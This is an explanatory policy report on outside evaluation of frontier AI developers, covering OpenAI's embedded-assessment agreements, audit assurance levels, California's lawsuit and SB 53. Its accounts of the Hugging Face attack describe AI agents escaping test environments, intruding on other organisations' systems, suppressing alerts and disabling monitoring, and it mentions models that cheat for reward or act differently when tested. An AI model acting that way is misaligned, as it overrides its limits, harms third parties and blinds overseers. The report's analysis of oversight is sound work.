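On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed the company to giving independent evaluators employee-level access. Altman made his matching pledge the same day, using the phrase "employee-like access". Neither pledge was part of a contract or an agreement with a regulator, so the only penalty for breaking it was bad publicity.

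Four days later OpenAI also promised to tell the public about incidents of misaligned behaviour, even before it has finished investigating them. Under its new framework, researchers report incidents to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI published details of six previously unreported incidents with the framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. One dated from October 2025, almost a year earlier. OpenAI judges which incidents qualify, although it says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

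The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its four steps include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to NDTV Profit and the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

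Altman's pledge covered how much evaluators could see, but the accord calls only for an outside assessment, so a company could satisfy it with a much shallower review than he had promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its assessors in November, it said the programme supported its commitments under the accord. The announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, as thezvi points out.

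### Accenture and the evaluators' letter

Anthropic chose both METR and the consultancy Accenture. It has a joint business group with Accenture, the kind of tie that the evaluators' open letter opposes.

Hiring a large consultancy has some advantages. Nonprofit evaluators are small, and assessing every leading developer continuously would take far more people than they have. Brundage and colleagues also expect a mixture of for-profit and nonprofit auditors, and list expanding the profession quickly among the most urgent challenges. Losing one assessment fee would matter little to a firm of Accenture's size, so the fee alone gives it little reason to assess Anthropic too favorably.

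The joint business is a greater concern. An evaluator that found Anthropic's models unsafe would damage the reputation of a product it helps to sell, and could lose much more than the fee. Disclosure lets readers discount a favourable finding but does not make the finding more reliable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of commercial influence, with mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between a developer and its auditor. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that developers cannot shop around for the most lenient auditor.

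METR's reviews of Anthropic are a useful comparison because METR published serious objections to the company's evidence. If Accenture's reports on the same models are consistently milder, readers will have reason to suspect that the business ties influenced them. This comparison is possible only if both organizations publish on overlapping questions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

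| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that existing tests missed? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | What do the insides of models reveal during training, and can this help to fix faults? |
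| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | A short pilot, starting with one training run | Six weeks from early December | A short pilot |
| Access | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring systems | Versions of the model saved during the run; records of training, tests and monitoring | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests; transcripts; safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
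| Contact with staff | Approved employees; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Under OpenAI's general promise of talks with responsible staff | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction and rules on what staff say | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models | Will publish findings as the work proceeds |

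METR's assessment covers reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. This can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed to a broader test of the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour, but they have not settled its scope.

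Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides a workspace and devices. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member involved and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The two organizations also plan a broader follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 to examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

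Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report. Axon's ethics board had no such channel when the chief executive ignored its vote. But the committee's decisions are not public, so outsiders may never learn what it does with the report.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most troubling term in any of the four agreements. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found in December that a similar model was dangerous, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but not Hugging Face or the public. Publishing results on an unreleased model may reveal OpenAI's plans to competitors, but OpenAI could have protected those plans by delaying publication or removing details.

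### How Apollo may use what employees tell it

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are better than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which did not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval.

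A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns by talking to employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently.

For example, suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a system for monitoring agents was switched off for two days in October because it was slowing down an urgent project. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI agrees, Apollo can report the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can still report the gap if it finds the missing days in the monitoring logs, because the finding no longer depends on the engineer. If OpenAI declines and the logs are outside the agreed access, Apollo cannot report that the system was off, but it can report that OpenAI refused an attestation and that this limits its conclusion about monitoring.

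The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip, and publishing an error would be unfair to the company. But OpenAI decides whether to confirm facts that may embarrass it, and it controls much of the evidence that could otherwise prove them. A reader who learns only that OpenAI refused an attestation cannot tell whether Apollo had heard something serious or a harmless rumour.

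The engineer might also never speak to Apollo. If employees approach the assessors without OpenAI's approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Employees with something awkward to say have good reason to stay quiet if their employer will know about the conversation beforehand.

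### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

Transluce, which has one of the four agreements, writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Critics say much the same about the other three agreements. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

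The agreements are also narrow. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed in October, when it outlined a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote then that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these points rest on METR's proposal and OpenAI's footnote. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

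Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were among the sharpest critics. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors had to negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access after Altman's promise. The three have a grievance against the company, but they also saw the negotiations from the inside. According to thezvi, they were ostensibly fired for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

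OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking important safety claims.

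That is a reasonable defence of the programme, but a poor defence of the claim to have matched Anthropic. A focused team with the right records may learn more about one training run than a team with employee-level access and no particular question, and internal messages contain personal and commercial matters unrelated to safety. OpenAI admitted these assessors voluntarily, and thezvi thinks they are credible partners doing valuable work. But Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month earlier, despite the lack of standards. Altman would have kept his word if he had promised "deep access for specific questions" in September.

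### Assurance levels for an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* offers a way to judge how much the agreements could establish. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, now heads AVERI, the organisation behind the paper, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The paper is not fully independent of the arrangements it is used to judge here, because its many authors included staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce.

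Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and can be more confident in the conclusion, whether it is favourable or not.

| Level | Length | Access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model from the outside; a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
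| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some view of model internals; internal documents; staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with inspections at short notice and checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

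The authors call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet practical. AAL-4, the top level, borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat. The authors think it may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

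The paper gives example conclusions for the two lower levels. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of work that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might report that they repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-1 auditor, by contrast, would read the procedure and ask staff whether they followed it.

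The paper also describes abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly and readers treat the result as a verdict on the whole. A company may submit its best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere, or change a model's settings after the audit. Its public product may be secure while its training systems are exposed. Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. The Hugging Face attack illustrates this last error well, because OpenAI had designed the test for isolated agents, but the agents did the most damage as a group.

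### Grading the agreements

The grades that follow rest on the published terms, and the completed work may deserve better or worse.

Transluce's six-week assessment fits AAL-1 best. Transluce will see safety documents and internal tests that an AAL-1 auditor might not get, but OpenAI will choose which ones.

Apollo comes closest to AAL-2, with a team of six working for four months and access to training data and monitoring records. It falls short because AAL-2 also calls for interviews with staff across several departments and a broad review of the company's practices, while Apollo is studying one danger.

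METR's assessment is deep but covers only one training run. The records should let METR draw conclusions from direct evidence, as an AAL-2 auditor would. A clean result would not be evidence about OpenAI's other runs, and treating it as reassurance about the whole company would be the mistake the paper warns against. I would place the assessment between AAL-1 and AAL-2 for that run, but I would not use it to grade OpenAI as a whole.

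Goodfire's work is hard to call an audit because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares it to contract work. He also notes that The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's training safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check.

METR's position at Anthropic is probably the closest in the industry to AAL-2, because METR's staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It is still well below AAL-3, which requires a full view of every model and the authority to examine anything. AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit, so Accenture could not qualify while Anthropic pays for its work, even if the two companies had no joint business.

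The Hugging Face investigation does not fit the scale well. The investigators spent six days on site, less time than even an AAL-1 audit is expected to take, yet they read raw records that few AAL-1 auditors would see. The free computing alone was worth about as much as a whole AAL-1 audit costs. This suggests the paper's estimates are too low for any audit that involves reading records of what thousands of agents did.

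### Who would set the standard

The November agreements have not yet produced findings that tell us much. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest, and Apollo's four months run into March if they began with the announcement. Transluce's list of refused requests will be worth reading as closely as its findings, because it will show what limits OpenAI set when an assessor asked for more.

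As OpenAI says, embedded assessment has no settled rules, but the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions for outside assessments. Transluce will use it to document its own assessments. Readers can use AEF-1 to tell when an assessor worked under poor conditions, but the standard cannot require a developer to offer better ones.

Brundage and colleagues want a stronger body to oversee AI auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that writes standards, subject to final government approval, and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The industry's own plan, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is still only a proposal. If developers control its rules, it could certify whatever access they already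 prefer to give. A useful early rule would bar companies from calling an assessor's access "employee-level" unless the assessor can talk to any employee without asking permission first.

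## OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general, and California's lawsuit

Altman's pledge on assessors' access was to the public, which has no practical way to enforce it. In October 2025 OpenAI had made other safety promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can take the company to court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over safety in November 2026, but he seems to have relied on general laws against misleading and endangering the public rather than those promises.

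### Why two states could set conditions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control over its for-profit business.

The shareholders of an ordinary company can sue directors who neglect their duties. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so American states generally leave such suits to their attorneys general. In Delaware the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's authority comes from a charities statute that covers nonprofits incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in the state, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

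Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After she and Bonta pressed OpenAI, it dropped the original plan. Its new plan was to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and leave the nonprofit in control.

Both officials agreed not to oppose this deal, but neither formally approved it. Their agreement mattered to OpenAI because a legal challenge from either state could have delayed or blocked the restructuring. Bonta's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection the next day.

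### What OpenAI agreed to

These are the main safety terms in the memorandum between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI. Delaware secured close equivalents of all five.

| Term | Operative words | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's directors decide safety questions on the mission alone | "consider only the Mission" | The nonprofit, by removing directors; the attorneys general |
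| The Safety and Security Committee approves the company's safety decisions | "an effective approval right" | The nonprofit, under a contract with the company; the attorneys general |
| The committee can require the company to reduce a risk | "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" | The committee, by using the power; the attorneys general, if OpenAI takes it away |
| Within a year, a second nonprofit director stays off the company's board | "will serve only on the NFP Board" | The attorneys general |
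| The company reports on its progress towards the mission | "fully public reports at least annually" | The attorneys general |

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance stockholders' financial interests against the public purpose, but OpenAI's directors may not consider those interests at all when they decide a safety or security question.

The committee is part of the nonprofit's board and can stop a release even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Neither Axon's ethics board nor OpenAI's wellbeing council had comparable power. But the committee consists of OpenAI directors, and the memorandum does not require them to consult outside safety experts. Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control.

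Before either state required it, OpenAI had said the committee held much of this power. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. OpenAI could then have abolished the committee as easily as Google abolished its council. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and both have accepted that the San Francisco Superior Court will settle disputes. Jennings would presumably rely on her general power to sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

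Users, employees and companies such as Hugging Face are not parties to the memorandum, so they can only ask the officials to act. In a letter described by the Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to assess whether OpenAI was complying with the memorandum and whether the nonprofit was independent enough.

The terms also have gaps. The committee can stop a release but is not required to, so if it approved a dangerous model in good faith, OpenAI would not have broken the memorandum. The memorandum does not define "safety and security". It also ties the approval right to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, which outsiders don't know in detail.

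The wording is also unclear about whether OpenAI can change the committee's power over releases. OpenAI promises that the committee will keep this power, then promises to give Bonta advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. OpenAI could argue that it only has to give notice. Bonta could answer that the notice clause covers other changes, since the first promise would otherwise mean little, and a court would have to decide between the two readings.

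Even the nonprofit's control of the company depends on a special class of stock, which the nonprofit's board may choose to give up. The board would have to give Bonta 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, so he could go to court but would have little time to prepare a case.

### Two requests for delay

When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

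In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Zico Kolter, the academic who chairs the committee, testified that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions or requests for data had held up a release many other times, and he reported no pushback. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, calls it encouraging.

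OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the company changed in the meantime. The two requests may predate the memorandum, because the committee has existed since 2024. Kolter also described requests, not orders. The committee may be so well respected that it never needs to give an order, or it may have asked only for short delays that OpenAI could easily accept. Publishing the dates and reasons, with sensitive details removed, would help outsiders tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

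### Staff and directors

Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Its September 2026 review covered 20 terms. The group found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It considered three potentially breached, including the rule that directors consider only the mission. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

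The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group's most practical complaint is that it found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations. When asked at the Musk trial about staff for safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

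Taylor's answer is reasonable about research, since a second safety laboratory inside the nonprofit might only duplicate the first. But overseeing research also takes staff, and without them the committee has to rely on the company for both the facts and the analysis. Outside assessors could help, since the committee will see Transluce's unredacted report and, unlike Transluce, can stop a release based on it.

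As of September 2026, all ten of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Every other member of the committee therefore helps run the company that the committee oversees. The nonprofit's strongest sanction is to remove the company's directors, but nine of the ten people voting would be company directors themselves.

In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, and both companies are OpenAI customers. The memorandum provides some protection against conflicts of interest, including annual training on directors' duties and Kolter's right to attend all the company's board meetings. But it leaves the company's board to judge which of its own directors are independent.

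### The July attack and the duty to the mission

Critics also see the Hugging Face attack as a possible breach of the rule on considering only the mission. Not For Private Gain points to OpenAI's own account of the weeks before the attack. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity by agents to the hacking tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The group suggests that a company thinking only about safety would have been more cautious.

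The evidence so far doesn't prove a breach. The rule binds directors, but employees seem to have made these decisions, perhaps without telling any director. Bonta would have to show that the directors decided to continue or wrongly left the decision to others, and that they gave weight to money. If employees misjudged the danger, they made a serious mistake but didn't break this rule.

The committee's power to stop a "release" might not have applied to an internal test, but its wider authority covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could probably have ordered better monitoring or a pause. OpenAI has not revealed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. It did say the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

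### The annual report and the second director

OpenAI had not yet issued its first mission report or appointed the second nonprofit-only director when Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026. The deadline for both was late October.

These modest terms are the easiest in the memorandum to enforce, because compliance depends on whether a qualifying director is in place, not on what the board was thinking. OpenAI has more discretion over the report, which the memorandum requires to "demonstrate" progress without listing what it must contain. A report on grants and new products might satisfy that wording without mentioning the committee. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover when the committee used its powers, what staff it has, and how it learned of safety incidents.

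### California's complaint

Bonta's office had been investigating the attack since September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Bonta announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 1 October, Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported, and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company, OpenAI Group.

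The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

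Some of the best evidence for this claim comes from OpenAI itself. The company has acknowledged that the monitors that read its agents' reasoning did not run on the July tests, which is hard to reconcile with a claim of constant oversight. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other companies may conclude that it is safer to disclose less, but Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so disclosing less is also risky once an official is asking questions.

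The same claim covers the intrusions. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of allowing agents to access other organisations' systems without authorisation. Laws against hacking usually require that the intruder acted knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI will presumably argue that it never meant its agents to leave the test, and the state may have to persuade a court that it is enough for OpenAI to have run a test it knew was not secure. The state could also argue that the practice was unfair even if it broke no hacking law.

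The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a harm to a right that the public shares. Classic examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such testing.

This claim seems harder to prove. California courts require a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, but the known intrusions have so far affected particular organisations, so the state needs to connect them to a continuing danger for everyone else. OpenAI can reply that society needs developers to test dangerous abilities before criminals discover them, but that doesn't justify using a test environment from which agents could escape.

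The complaint also reports that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI itself counted these episodes, and they may range from a brief connection to the wrong website to a serious intrusion. Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound comparable, but OpenAI says none of the others was as severe. The state points in particular to June 2026, when OpenAI's agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

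### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it builds and tests models, to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 episodes as one violation per named defendant, the two defendants would owe 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation per defendant for each of a million customers who saw a misleading statement, they would owe $5 billion. Any penalty against the foundation would also take money from the charity that Bonta is supposed to protect.

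A court order could matter more than the money. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that Stanford law professor Daniel Ho sees two possible benefits in the lawsuit. A judge could order better monitoring of agents, and the lawsuit could produce a fuller account of what happened because each side must hand over evidence. For example, the state could ask for the passages of the agents' reasoning that OpenAI kept out of METR's public report. A settlement before trial might keep much of this evidence private, though it could include new safety duties.

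OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the statement, reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he described an extensive and transparent effort since the attack to understand and address model misbehaviour. OpenAI also denies stonewalling the investigation and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. According to the complaint, the office received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

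Similar accidents at other laboratories may help OpenAI defend against the nuisance claim, because the court will consider whether OpenAI acted reasonably. They are a weaker defense against the deception claim. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, it misled customers regardless of what happened at other laboratories.

As of mid-November 2026 these were allegations, and no court had ruled on either claim.

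### Why the memorandum may not matter to the lawsuit

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not the charity law behind the memorandum. The introduction, which sets out the state's case, does not mention the memorandum.

Bonta had practical reasons to leave it out. To prove that directors broke the rule on considering only the mission, he would need evidence of what they knew and why they acted. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. That law also provides for penalties, while the memorandum sets none. He could sign the memorandum and still sue on other grounds because it expressly preserves each side's rights in other litigation.

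The agreement might still help him indirectly. It entitles his office to quarterly meetings with senior people from the company and twice-yearly meetings with nonprofit directors. A judge could also model an order on the clause about releases, for instance by requiring the committee's approval before OpenAI runs hacking tests on its most capable models.

### When a public statement becomes a legal liability

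Courts usually treat vague reassurances such as "we take safety seriously" as ordinary promotion. Bonta therefore has to identify specific factual claims by OpenAI and show that a reasonable reader would have taken them to cover tests of unreleased models. He also has to show that the claims were false or misleading when OpenAI made them.

The attorney general has to show that the public was likely to be misled, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any customer relied on the statement. A private plaintiff suing under the same California law must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Few ChatGPT subscribers could show such a loss from a hacking test, which is one reason a case like this needs a public official to bring it.

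Both sides will probably cite OpenAI's past warnings about AI cyberattacks. Bonta says OpenAI should have foreseen the attack because it had been giving such warnings for nearly a decade. OpenAI could answer that the public had heard those warnings for years and so knew OpenAI's safeguards might fail. That would be a persuasive defense of a statement like "we work to contain these risks", but a much weaker defense of a specific claim that monitoring was in place when it was not.

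A promise about the future is harder to sue over. The state could probably treat Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" as deception only if it had evidence that OpenAI did not intend to keep the pledge when he made it. A later decision to offer less would not be enough by itself. The phrase is also vague enough that OpenAI could dispute what it promised.

Expert advice can also become evidence in court. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General. The experts could not make OpenAI follow their advice, but if Florida can prove that the warnings reached the company, OpenAI will find it harder to say that it did not know of the danger. It would have had the same problem if it had launched adult mode despite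 its wellbeing council's unanimous objection and then told parents that the feature was safe.

Investors may be the next group able to sue OpenAI, which reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. American securities law makes a company liable for materially false statements in the documents it files for such a sale, even if it made them by mistake. If OpenAI said in those documents that the committee could halt any release, but its unpublished contract with the nonprofit allowed exceptions important enough to affect the shares' value, investors who lost money could sue without waiting for Bonta or Jennings.

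But their lawsuit would protect a narrower interest. If OpenAI's agents attacked an organisation and OpenAI's share price fell as a result, investors could recover their losses, but the organisation would need a separate legal claim. OpenAI could also reduce its legal exposure by warning investors that its safeguards might fail, without improving the safeguards.

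## State laws on outside assessment, from California to Illinois

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to use any. Consumer and securities law can punish a company for lying about outside experts, but does not require it to say anything about them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

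### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Each time the company deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

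A large developer that launches a model nobody outside the company has tested can comply by truthfully reporting that no third-party evaluators were involved. If a consultancy spent two days with the model, the developer can report that one outside firm took part. The statute does not require it to name the firm, say which version the firm tested or publish the firm's report.

Even so, a required statement is more useful than no disclosure, which Wang and colleagues often had to score as zero. A large developer must now put an answer on record, and California can penalise it if the answer is false.

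The law also lets a developer redact only trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security from these documents. The developer must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material it removed and why. Anthropic already did something similar voluntarily in its sabotage reports, but SB 53 does not require an outsider like METR to read the original and check the reasons for the redactions.

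SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, and in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Harm to many users in separate chatbot conversations would not normally meet this definition. OpenAI could therefore have launched adult mode without mentioning its wellbeing council's objection in any SB 53 document.

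### The audit that California dropped

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models, and then convened experts to propose a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The experts recommended third-party assessments, so the committee amended SB 53 to require an annual outside audit of whether each developer complied with its own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The version Newsom signed does not require them.

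The shortage of auditors was a better reason for delay than the expense of audits. By Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate, their most basic audit would cost at most 0.12% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large. But the draft already had the late start that a shortage would justify.

Without an audit, the attorney general has no regular source of independent evidence on whether a company follows its framework, and has to rely on what the company publishes, what employees report and what becomes known after an accident.

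Disclosure may also become less useful as models improve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps the method secret, so requiring disclosure could fix that. A frontier model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, so its developer could publish every result honestly and still be wrong about the model. Outside assessors would at least bring different tests and assumptions, although the paper argues that even full access to a model and its training records would not solve this problem.

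### Penalties under SB 53

A large developer violates SB 53 if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Civil penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for them, so a company could not do so even if an AI agent had broken into its servers.

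The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Several violations could cost more, but the statute does not specify how to count them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is also unclear what counts as breaking a framework.

The statute gives a developer a defence for a false statement made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, but no matching defence for failing to comply with its framework. A developer that promises an outside test of every model may therefore owe a penalty if it launches a model without one because the tester withdrew, even if it tried honestly to arrange the test. It would owe nothing if it had promised only to consider outside tests.

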